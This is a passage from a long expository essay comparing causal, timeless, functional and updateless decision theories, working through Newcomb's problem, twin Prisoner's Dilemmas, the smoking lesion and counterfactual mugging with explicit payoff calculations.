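At q = 1 the two options differ by $50 million, and Soares and Fallenstein note that the program would then pay $49 million to stop anyone from installing the refusal. Starting earlier would not help, because the prediction is based on the original code, and from its first moment of operation the program treats what that code does elsewhere as independent of its own choices. They conclude that programmers cannot count on a CDT program to correct its own decision theory.

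### Three tests of simplicity

orthonormal's fifth condition combines several demands, and a repair can meet one while failing another. Three tests separate them: how long the rule is, whether one principle yields all its verdicts, and whether it gives an answer in cases that its designer did not have in mind.

All three repairs are short. The CliqueBot needs one short clause per problem. Binding adds nothing to CDT, which already ranks acts, including the act of hiring an assistant. The self-rewriting program adds nothing either, although its successor needs a cutoff time and two ways of treating correlations. But length is a weak test of whether a repair is ad hoc. Arbital's counterexample is "always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet", a very simple rule that even recommends itself, since Alphabetical Decision Theory comes before Causal.

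The demand for a single principle counts against the CliqueBot. CDT's principle favours defection in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so the program cooperates only because one clause requires it, and takes one box only because another does. Nothing connects the clauses, even though the copy's move plays the same part in the Prisoner's Dilemma as Omega's prediction does in Newcomb's problem. Binding and rewriting meet the demand, because the principle of choosing the act with the best effects explains everything the agent does, including its payments to the retro blackmailer. If a rule is ad hoc when it names a particular problem or opponent and this doesn't follow from the general principle, neither binding nor rewriting is ad hoc.

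The successor looks worse when considered on its own, because nothing in its present situation explains why 7am should matter. Arbital compares such exceptions to a theory of evidence that works normally, except that one should believe whatever Fred from accounting says on matters dealing with him. The comparison is a little unfair, because CDT explains the 7am cutoff but nothing explains the exception for Fred. Still, one can justify the successor's choices only by appealing to its history.

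A three-player game shows how the repairs handle new cases. Suppose each player can pay 10 to give every player, including itself, 6. A player who pays alone loses 4, and each player does 4 better by withholding, whatever the others do. X plays with its copy and with a program that never pays. If X and its copy both pay, each gains 2, and if neither pays, each gets 0. X's CliqueBot clause covers only the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, so X falls back on CDT and withholds. Its programmer could add a clause for this game, but would then have to decide separately what X should do with four players, or with two different cliques. The same gap appears in two-player games. A reader asked orthonormal whether a CliqueBot would give up 1 for its copy to gain 2, and he replied that one could program it either way.

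An agent that binds or rewrites itself before the copying can calculate that paying yields 2 and withholding yields 0, so these two repairs extend to the new game unchanged. They fail if the copying happens before the agent can bind or rewrite itself. The self-rewriting program then withholds, and both copies get 0.

### Commitment as a separate subject

Many defenders of CDT would say it needs no repair. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, the philosopher James Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one and is rich. Joyce argues that Rachel can admit she would be better off as Irene's type without approving of Irene's choice, because she is only wishing for Irene's options. On this view, a theory of choice identifies the best act in the agent's actual situation, and what an agent should make its future self do is a separate question about commitment. Adding an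 account of commitment to CDT therefore doesn't patch the theory, any more than adding medical knowledge would. Similarly, many philosophers think utilitarianism could be true even if people who constantly calculate utilities do more harm than good.

One can go further and treat TDT and UDT themselves as theories of commitment. UDT would then describe a general commitment that every agent should make as soon as possible, which is to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to doing, without implying that leaving $1,000 behind is rational once the boxes are full. Because the commitment is general, the agent doesn't need to know about each problem in advance. The recommended behaviour stays the same, but it may be easier to accept as keeping to an earlier plan than as the best choice at the time.

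Arbital replies that this divides rationality into two subjects, "rational decisions" and a complicated, supposedly irrational algorithm that a rational agent would try to force on its future self. A single principle that covers both is simpler, and agents who follow it don't spend money binding and unbinding themselves. The alphabetical rule is also simple and self-consistent, so Arbital also relies on the claims that the newer theories require no false beliefs and that their followers end up rich in a wider class of problems.

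The general commitment also differs from the one CDT recommends. A CDT agent commits itself only for predictions that its commitment can cause, so it still pays the retro blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein find that this is true even of a version of CDT that chooses whole policies and therefore refuses ordinary blackmail. To refuse retro blackmail, the agent has to treat its own decision as determining what the researcher's simulation of it decides, and causal reasoning does not allow this.

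In orthonormal's tournament, the separation between choice and commitment does little to help CDT. Programs cannot rewrite themselves, so only the programmer can commit them to a choice in advance. A programmer who follows CDT and submits the code before anyone has read it would want a program that takes one box and cooperates with its copies, and so would an advocate of TDT. They may disagree about whether the program's choices are rational, but the five conditions cover only what it chooses and how simple its rule is. Either programmer still has to write a rule that determines what depends on the program's output when other programs can read or run its code.

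## Timeless decision theory: choosing the output of a computation

When the CDT program considers an option, it substitutes the hypothetical output into the code of the game but not into the code of its opponent. Timeless decision theory (TDT) substitutes it everywhere the agent's computation has an effect. Yudkowsky designed the theory for agents in general, so he uses diagrams of what depends on what instead of program code. He takes most of the formal methods from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

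### Seeing and doing

A causal graph consists of variables with arrows between them, and each arrow runs from a variable to something it directly affects. In Yudkowsky's example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. To get the probability of a complete combination of values, one multiplies the probability of each variable given its direct causes:

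P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Someone who sees a wet sidewalk should think it more likely that it has rained. Someone who has just poured water on the sidewalk should not. Pearl represents the pouring by an intervention, do(wet), which removes the arrows into "wet", sets its value by hand, and recalculates only what lies downstream. In the formula, the factor for "wet" drops out:

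P(season, rain, sprinkler, slippery | do(wet)) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(slippery | wet)

Rain keeps its old probability, and only the slipperiness changes.

CDT calculates the probability that a state would hold if the agent did a certain act by intervening on that act. In Yudkowsky's causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's state of mind at 7am is a common cause of the prediction and of the act at 8am. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from the state of mind to the act. The opaque box is not downstream of the act, so the probability that it is full stays the same whichever act the agent chooses, and CDT takes both boxes.

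### A node for an unknown answer

Yudkowsky argues that a graph of physical causes can be incomplete. Causal graphs assume the Markov condition, which implies that if neither of two variables affects the other, someone who knows all their common causes can learn nothing more about one from the other.

Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has checked both transistor by transistor. She hasn't worked out the answer, but she knows it is either 669,186 or 669,168 and thinks each equally likely. If the causal graph contains only physical causes, she already knows all the relevant ones, so she should treat the two displays as independent. She would then assign a 25% chance to seeing 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune, and a bet that pays $100 in that case would be worth $25 to her. Yudkowsky points out that nobody would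 pay even 10 cents for it.

Yudkowsky solves this by adding a node for the answer itself, with an arrow to each display. When the observer sees the display in Mongolia, she infers the value of the node and from that what the calculator on Neptune will show, although no signal has passed between the calculators. The node represents the ignorance of a reasoner who can't work out everything her beliefs imply. He does not claim that the product of two numbers is an object that moves the displays.

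The node must stand for a computation, by which he means an algorithm together with all its inputs. The output of multiplication depends on the inputs, but 678 × 987 has the same output wherever it is computed.

An agent's decision can be the output of a computation too. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. The experimenters copy Andy just after 7am, run the copy through the whole experiment, and fill the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. Andy himself chooses at 8am. Someone who knew every detail of Andy's state at 7am, but could not work out what he would decide, would still expect the two choices to match. The graph therefore needs a node, C, for the output of Andy's decision computation:

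- C → Andy's act → payoff
- C → the copy's act → contents of the opaque box → payoff

Andy's state at 7am has arrows to both acts, because it determines which computation Andy and the copy are running. It has no arrow to C, because altering Andy's brain could make him run a different computation but could not change what a given computation returns.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments for this graph concerns Bob, a causal theorist who watches a thousand people play. Whenever he sees somebody take only the opaque box, Bob correctly expects it to contain a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he evaluates his options with a graph in which the contents of the box do not depend on his choice. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should be a special case. A causal theorist can reasonably answer that Bob was observing the others but is now intervening, and that Pearl's method is designed to distinguish the two.

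Yudkowsky's other complaint is harder to dismiss. The predictor might run an exact copy of Bob. In that case, when Bob asks what would happen if he took one box, he imagines the same computation returning one answer in the copy and another in himself, which he can see is impossible.

### The rule

A TDT agent makes the same kind of intervention as a CDT agent, but on C instead of on its act. With U(o) for the utility of outcome o, the two rules are:

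- CDT: choose the a that maximizes Σ U(o) × P(o | do(act = a))
- TDT: choose the a that maximizes Σ U(o) × P(o | do(C = a))

Here C is the output of the computation that evaluates the formula. Yudkowsky's paper gives the rule only in words and puts off the formal version. The TDT line above simplifies a formula from his 2009 forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

The rule refers to itself, but this isn't a problem. The agent can name C without knowing its value, using the same quining trick that the tournament programs use to obtain their own code. Because the intervention supplies a value for C, the agent also doesn't need to run itself to find one, which would lead to an endless regress.

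TDT also avoids spurious conditionals. The agent sets C to an option in the graph and follows the arrows, so the payoff it calculates for that option doesn't depend on whether the agent later chooses it.

### Newcomb's problem

Suppose the agent faces a predictor that is right with probability p, whichever option the agent chooses, instead of Andy's exact copy. The graph then has an arrow from C to the prediction, which matches C with that probability.

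1. Set C to "one box". The agent takes one box, and the box is full with probability p. The expected value is 1,000,000p.
2. Set C to "two boxes". The agent takes both, and the opaque box is full only if the predictor has made a mistake, which has probability 1 − p. The expected value is 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p).
3. One box is better if 1,000,000p > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). This simplifies to 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005.

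*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Taking one box then yields $990,000 on average, and taking both yields $11,000.

A CDT agent could use the same graph and still take both boxes, because its intervention removes the arrow from C to the act.

TDT has the same threshold as EDT, 0.5005, but for TDT p has to measure how closely the prediction follows C. This is clearer in another model of an imperfect predictor that Yudkowsky mentions, where the predictor runs the agent's computation with probability g and otherwise does something unrelated to it. One-boxing then raises the probability of a full box by g, which is worth $1,000,000g, and costs the agent $1,000, so it is the better choice if g is more than 0.001. If the predictor tosses a fair coin whenever it doesn't run the computation, then p = g + (1 − g)/2, and g = 0.001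 gives the same threshold of 0.5005.

TDT's choice does not depend on when the predictor examined the agent. If a program has used TDT from the start, C has arrows to the predictions of both the Omega that scanned the program at 6am and the one that scanned it at 8am. The program therefore takes one box from each Omega, while the successor that CDT recommends takes one box only from the Omega that scanned at 8am.

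### Copies and other opponents

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, C has an arrow to each player's move. If C is set to "cooperate", both players cooperate and the agent gets 50. If C is set to "defect", both defect and the agent gets 30, so TDT cooperates. TDT doesn't consider the outcomes worth 70 and 10, because they would require the same computation to return two different answers.

If the copy is imperfect, the outcomes in which the two players move differently also matter. Let r be the probability that the other player's move matches C. Cooperating is then worth 50r + 10(1 − r) = 10 + 40r, and defecting is worth 30r + 70(1 − r) = 70 − 40r, so cooperating is better only if r is above 0.75. This threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem because the payoffs are different. Yudkowsky and Soares use payoffs that match Newcomb's in their version. Each player gets $1,000,000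 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. With those payoffs the threshold is again 0.5005.

When the opponent is a program that always defects or always cooperates, no arrow runs from C to the opponent's move. Intervening on C then changes only the agent's own move, so TDT defects. Against the program that always cooperates, TDT therefore gets 70, while the shortcut based on proving that the two outputs are equal got only 50.

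TDT needs no further rule for larger groups. In the earlier game where each player can pay 10 to give everyone 6, C has arrows to the moves of the agent and its copy, but not to the move of the program that never pays. A TDT agent therefore compares a gain of 2 from paying with 0 from not paying, and pays, even if the copy was made before the agent heard of the game. The program that never pays gains more, 12.

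Wei Dai turned this advantage of free riders into an objection in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In his example, a player submits a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with Omega's TDT programs, which know what kind of program the player submitted. Mutual cooperation gives each program 5, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each TDT program has an even chance of facing another TDT program or the submitted one. If the player submits a CDT program, it will defect. A TDT program that cooperates then expects 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5, because another TDT program would also cooperate. If it defects, it gets 1, because either opponent would defect too. The TDT programs therefore cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6. A TDT program in its place would have gotten 5, so even a player who follows TDT should submit a CDT program.

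Yudkowsky replied that his claim covers only problems in which the other parties respond to the agent's decision, whereas Dai's programs respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs. He also suggested that TDT programs might defect against anyone who submits a CDT program, to remove the incentive to submit one, but he considered it an open question who gets to move first in such contests. Dai's example shows that a TDT agent can have reason to replace itself with something else, but not that TDT chooses badly within the game, where 2.5 is better than 1.

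### The smoking lesion

Yudkowsky's version of the smoking lesion, Solomon's Problem, involves a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Chewing gum offers some protection against the abscesses. The death rates are:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Does not have the gene | 8% | 11% |

The gene has arrows to the abscesses and the act. C has an arrow to the act but none to the gene, so the probability q that the agent has the gene is the same whether C is "chew" or "don't chew". Chewing lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points for someone with the gene and by 3 for someone without it, so it is better for every value of q. TDT therefore chews, as CDT does.

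The same reasoning applies to the earlier smoking example. Smoking is worth 1,000 − 1,000,000q and abstaining is worth −1,000,000q, so TDT recommends smoking. Newcomb's problem has, in effect, the same payoffs, but C has an arrow to the prediction there, while it has no arrow to the lesion in the smoking example.

The gene does influence how people decide. In Yudkowsky's story about this influence, people without the gene are evidential decision theorists, who avoid gum, while people with it run a different computation and chew gum. Each computation has its own node, and the gene determines which node controls a person's act. Louie doesn't know whether he has the gene, so he doesn't know which node controls his act. But neither node has an arrow to the gene, so he can't make himself less likely to have it by changing what his computation returns.

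An EDT agent in Louie's position would reason that if it avoided gum, it would probably not have the gene. Yudkowsky objects that the agent is imagining a change in its own act while everyone else who runs the same computation acts as before. If the computation returned "avoid gum", all of them would avoid it, so avoiding gum would no longer be a sign that someone lacks the gene.

Ellery Eells developed the defence of EDT that appeals to an agent's knowledge of its own desires, and he concluded that this defence also leads an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. TDT avoids that conclusion because of the extra node. An agent that knows its own initial state knows which computation it is running, so its decision gives it no further evidence about the gene. But it does not yet know the computation's output, and the prediction still depends on that output.

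Yudkowsky and Soares work out a similar case in which the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking. The agent can't tell which of two sets of preferences it has, and each set goes with a different decision function. The lesion's function controls the act only if the agent has the lesion, so smoking is better by q × $1,000. They also call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation for an EDT agent to consider. This criticism makes the problem weaker evidence against EDT but doesn't change TDT's answer.

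### From TDT to functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), the 2017 formulation, keeps the central idea of intervening on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as:

FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome, P the agent's probabilities, G its graph, and x its observations. The node FDT(P, G, x) represents the function's output on these inputs and replaces C.

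TDT and FDT treat observations differently. The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* conditions on the rest of the universe, whereas an FDT agent doesn't condition its probabilities on what it sees. Instead, a new observation changes which node the agent intervenes on, with separate nodes for the function's output on seeing a full box and its output on seeing an empty one. The FDT paper states a preference for a version that chooses whole policies, as UDT does, but doesn't need it for the problems it covers.

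Yudkowsky had put off formalizing TDT partly because he wanted to add steps related to ratifiability, Richard Jeffrey's requirement that a choice still look best to an agent who expects to make it. FDT does not include these steps.

The arrows in FDT represent "subjunctive dependence". If two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies the display of a calculator in Paris would have written something else if the display had been different. Mere correlation is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If that calculator and another one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

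### What the rule takes as given

The TDT and FDT formulas each give the answers to all the problems above without referring to predictors, copies, genes or any particular game. Only the graph changes between problems. The CliqueBot, by contrast, needs a separate clause for each problem.

TDT's answers depend on the graph, however. It takes both boxes if the graph omits the arrow from C to the prediction, and it could abstain from smoking if the graph has an extra arrow from C to the lesion. Neither version of the theory gives a general method for choosing the right arrows before applying the rule.

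In the easy case, another computation provably returns the same output as the agent's, so the two can share a node even if they take different steps. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the young Gauss, who summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. A predictor could likewise use a shortcut that is certain to give Andy's answer. If a predictor is merely reliable, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from C to the prediction and attaches a probability to it, as in the calculation with p. He calls his reasoning for this "somewhat ad-hoc" and attributes this to the kind of graph he is using, which suits physical mechanisms better than mathematical proofs. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he lists other gaps, including how to handle computations that reason about one another in the abstract without simulating each other.

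Under this rule, the agent must also consider impossibilities. If its computation in fact returns "one box", it could not have returned "two boxes", any more than 678 × 987 could have been 669,168. Yudkowsky accepts this and replies that the agent does not know which options are impossible until it has finished deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is at least a coherent supposition. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor studied the agent's actual function and the agent must still imagine that function behaving differently.

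CDT also relies on a graph that it doesn't supply, but Pearl has explained how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has done the same for the arrows FDT needs, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. TDT therefore doesn't yet meet orthonormal's first condition, that a better theory be at least as formalizable as CDT. The gap also affects the simplicity condition, since the rule contains no clause for recognising a predictor only because whoever draws the graph has already recognised one.

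## Updateless decision theory: choosing a policy

A TDT agent updates on its observations, then works out what would follow if its computation returned a different output. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) omits the update. Dai proposed UDT in August 2009, before Yudkowsky had published the details of TDT, and drew partly on ideas already being discussed on LessWrong. He describes the agent and its surroundings as programs, so UDT does not need a causal graph.

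### World programs

*Towards a New Decision Theory* models the agent as a program, S, that receives all its memories and sensory data as an input, X, and has to choose an output, Y. The agent has preferences about a list of world programs, P₁, P₂, and so on, each representing a way the universe might be. Some of these programs call S as a subroutine, just as a physical universe might contain the computer that runs the agent.

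If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with that input receives Y. A world program might instead contain a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output. The choice of Y also determines what those subroutines return. Dai calls such effects logical consequences. S usually can't compute them all, so he gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely they are, though he doesn't explain how to build one.

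Let E₁ be the complete history of what happens when P₁ runs, and so on for the other programs. U is the agent's utility for a whole list of histories. P_Y is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to such a list if S returns Y on input X. The rule is:

UDT: choose the Y that maximizes Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

Often, what the agent wants in one world program doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Its preferences then reduce to a utility for each history and a fixed weight for each program. The weights work like prior probabilities, except that the agent never revises them.

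Newcomb's problem can be written as a world program with three steps. The program runs Omega's predictor on S and fills the opaque box if the prediction is "one box", then calls S to get the agent's choice, and then pays out. The output of S matters in the first step as well as the second. If the predictor matches S 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, as under TDT, so S takes one box.

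In the smoking lesion, the world program determines whether the agent has the lesion without calling S, so the probability of the lesion is the same for either output, and S smokes. But the lesion is supposed to influence the choice, so it must interfere with S. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, answers that UDT treats the code of S as entirely the agent's to choose, and so discards the correlation. A commenter thought that reframing the problem to get the right answer looked like cheating. The worry is reasonable, because UDT's answer depends on how someone writes the world program, much as TDT's depends on how someone draws the graph.

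### Evidence without updating

An agent that never revises its weights can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S sees the colours drawn so far and states a probability that the next ball is red. The world program scores these statements with a logarithmic rule, which rewards S for stating the true frequency.

S's output for the input "red" affects only runs in which the first ball is red. The second ball is also red in four ninths of those runs, so the best output is 4/9. A Bayesian who updated on a red first ball would give the same answer.

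The two methods agree because if an output makes no difference in some world program, that program adds the same amount to the value of every option, so S can ignore it. A Bayesian would also rescale the remaining weights to add up to one, but that doesn't change which option is best. The methods can disagree only when the output on one input has effects in a world where the agent receives a different input, which predictors make possible.

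### Paying after the fact

Parfit's hitchhiker is stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. AlephNeil assigns a utility of 0 to being left behind and 10 to being rescued, and deducts 1 for paying.

Once the hitchhiker is in town, paying leaves him with 9 and refusing leaves him with 10. A CDT agent refuses. So does an EDT agent, because it already knows that it has been rescued. A driver who foresees this leaves either agent in the desert with 0. A UDT agent compares the two policies from the start and pays, because paying is worth 9 and refusing is worth 0. If the driver is right only with probability p, paying is worth 9p and refusing is worth 10(1 − p), so paying is better when p is above 10/19, or about 53%.

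Unlike the payer in this story, the payer in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gets nothing for the money. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Omega is honest and predicts perfectly, and the agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed tails.

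| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

S's output when Omega asks for the money affects the tails world directly and the heads world through Omega's prediction. Both worlds keep their weight of one half after the agent sees tails, so S pays. If Omega is imperfect but predicts either policy correctly with the same probability p, paying is still better as long as p is above 0.505.

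Under TDT as Yudkowsky first stated it, the agent instead refuses to pay. The formula conditions on the coin having landed tails, and C, the node for the output of the agent's computation, has no arrow to the coin. The heads world therefore drops out of the calculation, and the agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing. TDT's answer is less clear for the hitchhiker, because the rescue depends on C through the driver's prediction. If the agent sets C to "refuse" and recalculates everything downstream, it concludes that it would have been left in the desert, so it pays. If it holds the rescue fixed because it has already happened, it refuses.

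### Better on average

The second condition in *Decision Theories* is that a new theory's answers be at least as good as CDT's. In counterfactual mugging, UDT meets this condition if "at least as good" refers to the average over rounds, but not if it applies to each round. Suppose agents play 1,000 rounds and the coin lands tails in 500 of them. A UDT agent pays $50,000 and receives $5,000,000, while a CDT agent neither pays nor receives anything. But the CDT agent finishes $100 ahead in each tails round.

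The average is the natural measure in orthonormal's tournament, where each programmer wants the highest average payoff per round. It is harder to defend for Nesov's agent, which plays only once, so the average is over rounds that could have happened.

Threats can have the same effect without a coin. In *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki entry, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Suppose she loses 5 from a theft and another 20 from carrying out the threat. Suppose also that Bob steals every round from people who let thefts go, but only once in 100 rounds from people who retaliate. Alice then loses 5 per round if her policy is to let thefts go and an average of 0.25 if it is to retaliate, though she loses 25 in the round when Bob does steal. Once a theft has happened, CDT recommends letting it go, while UDT recommends retaliating.

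Whether a UDT agent should act on what it has learned can depend on what the predictor takes into account. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe a mugging with a coin of unknown bias, where Omega asks for $10 on one side and offers $100 on the other. The agent sees some practice tosses before the deciding toss. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the chance of the side on which Omega asks is below 10/11. If Omega instead bases the reward on how likely the agent is to pay across all the practice tosses it could have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what the tosses showed.

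### Choosing every response at once

Dai's original rule, now called UDT 1.0, chooses an output only for the input the agent has received. In 2010 he found a problem that this rule can't reliably solve. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Consider copy 1, which needs to know what its choice implies about copy 2:

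1. Suppose that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 also chooses A. By symmetry, if copy 1 chooses B, so does copy 2. Both options are then worth $0.
2. Suppose instead that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and the other way round. Both options are then worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

UDT 1.0 would succeed if the mathematical intuition happened to lead copy 1 to expect copy 2 to choose B, and copy 2 to expect copy 1 to choose A, but nothing in the rule makes this happen.

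Dai's solution, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside and compares complete policies. There are four:

| | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | A | A | $0 |
| Second policy | B | B | $0 |
| Third policy | A | B | $10 |
| Fourth policy | B | A | $10 |

The third and fourth policies are equally good, but the copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way. If they settle on the third, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

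Demski and colleagues write the two rules in a form that makes the change easy to see. Here o is an observation, a is an act, π is a policy, π* is the agent's own policy, and the expected utility uses the agent's prior probabilities:

- UDT 1.0: π*(o) is the a that maximizes E(U | π*(o) = a)
- UDT 1.1: π* is the π that maximizes E(U | π* = π)

UDT 1.0 can also settle on an acceptable policy when a better one is available. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent thinks its simulated self will choose $20 with probability q, whatever the agent itself does. The expected value of choosing $20 is then 20q and that of choosing $10 is 10(1 − q), so an agent with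 q below one third chooses $10. If it has the same expectation whichever way the coin lands, it gets $10 every time. UDT 1.1 considers the policy of always choosing $20 and adopts it.

UDT 1.1 requires much more computation, however. An agent with two acts and 20 possible observations must compare 2²⁰ policies, more than a million. The solution also relies on the copies having the same code and preferences. Dai saw the example as a bad sign for cooperation between agents that differ in either respect, because logical correlation hadn't been enough to coordinate an agent even with its own copy.

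### Two separate ingredients

UDT differs from CDT in two ways. It chooses a policy without updating on what it has observed, and it counts logical consequences as well as causal ones. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate these differences using graphs with one node for the agent's act and another for its policy. An "updateful" theory evaluates acts given what the agent has observed, while an "updateless" theory evaluates policies without conditioning on observations. Each kind has an evidential, a causal and a functional version. The causal version's graph contains only physical causes, while the functional version's also contains logical dependence.

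They apply the six resulting theories to three problems. One is a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
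| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The transparent version shows what the updateless part contributes. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes usually finds the second one empty and averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent that takes one box if the second is full and both if it is empty averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A CDT or EDT agent would bind itself to that policy in advance, but without such a commitment it would take both boxes after seeing that the second is full.

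Updateless CDT evaluates a policy by what would happen if the agent's own policy were physically different. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the policy causes the prediction, so the agent takes one box. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent's policy and its twin's come from the same source code, but physically changing how that code runs in one of them would not change the other, so the agent defects. FDT accounts for the logical dependence between the two policies by considering a change in what the code returns wherever it runs, so an FDT agent cooperates.

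The table's entry for updateless CDT in Newcomb's problem depends on this way of drawing the graph. If Omega had instead copied the agent's code beforehand and run the copy, the copy would be related to the agent as the twin is, and updateless CDT would take both boxes. This fits Soares and Fallenstein's finding that a version of CDT that chooses policies still pays the retro blackmailer. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a similar effect in counterfactual mugging. A CDT agent will commit to paying if it gets the chance before Omega scans it, but it will refuse to commit after the scan, even if the coin is still in the air. An EDT agent will usually commit at any time until it sees how the coin landed.

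orthonormal's conditions on Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma require only logical dependence, since updateful FDT already takes one box and cooperates with its twin. The updateless part earns its place in other problems, such as counterfactual mugging, where it is also most controversial.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs no theory of logical causes, and they find that it seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion. UDT is hard to place in the table. Dai prefers to condition on the agent's output, as EDT does, but MacDermott and colleagues group UDT with FDT and note that it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the lesion.

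### Whether the agent has a reason to pay

Nesov himself states the main objection to paying in counterfactual mugging, which is that once the coin has landed tails, the agent will never see the $10,000 and gains nothing by giving up $100. He also rules out the easy replies by stipulating that the agent had no chance to bind itself beforehand and will never meet Omega again. Wolfgang Schwarz raises a similar objection to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see what is in the boxes, and taking both is certain to leave it $1,000 richer than taking one.

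One common reply is that anyone who didn't yet know how the coin had landed would want to be the sort of person who pays, and that being this sort of person means paying when asked. This reply is not enough by itself, because Joyce's Rachel could wish she had been a payer, since payers do better on average, and still see no reason to hand over the money now.

A stronger reply starts from the agent's preferences. In Dai's formula, utility depends on the histories of all the world programs, including those the agent now knows it isn't in. An agent with such preferences has an ordinary reason to pay, because it gives up $100 in one world to gain $10,000 in another that it cares about equally. This reason doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the world it is in, and the formula doesn't prove that such an agent is mistaken. AlephNeil supports the wider preferences with the view that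 every outcome of a random event occurs in some parallel universe. But Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all such universes, so this argument doesn't cover his case.

The agent may also be unsure which world it is in. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, the simulated agent also hears that the coin landed tails. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the real one or the simulation, and cares about the real one's money, calculates that paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, so even a CDT agent would pay. This is a good reason to pay if Omega uses such a simulation, but Omega might predict the agent without simulating anything that could reason this way.

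Some LessWrong writers have tried to strengthen the case with a symmetric game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that would pay in both cases always gains $9,900, and one that would refuse in both gets nothing. However, an agent that updates on the coin could also pay here if it believed it would make the same choice in either case. The game therefore supports taking account of the logical dependence between choices more clearly than it supports not updating on the coin.

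Another difficulty is where the weights come from. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives No-mega a probability of r and Omega 1 − r. Paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − r) and refusing is worth 10,000r, so the agent should pay only if r is below about 0.33. A UDT agent still takes No-mega into account after meeting Omega, because its response to Omega also determines what it would have received from No-mega. Two UDT agents with the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether to pay if their priors differ.

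### Whether the agent would keep its own rule

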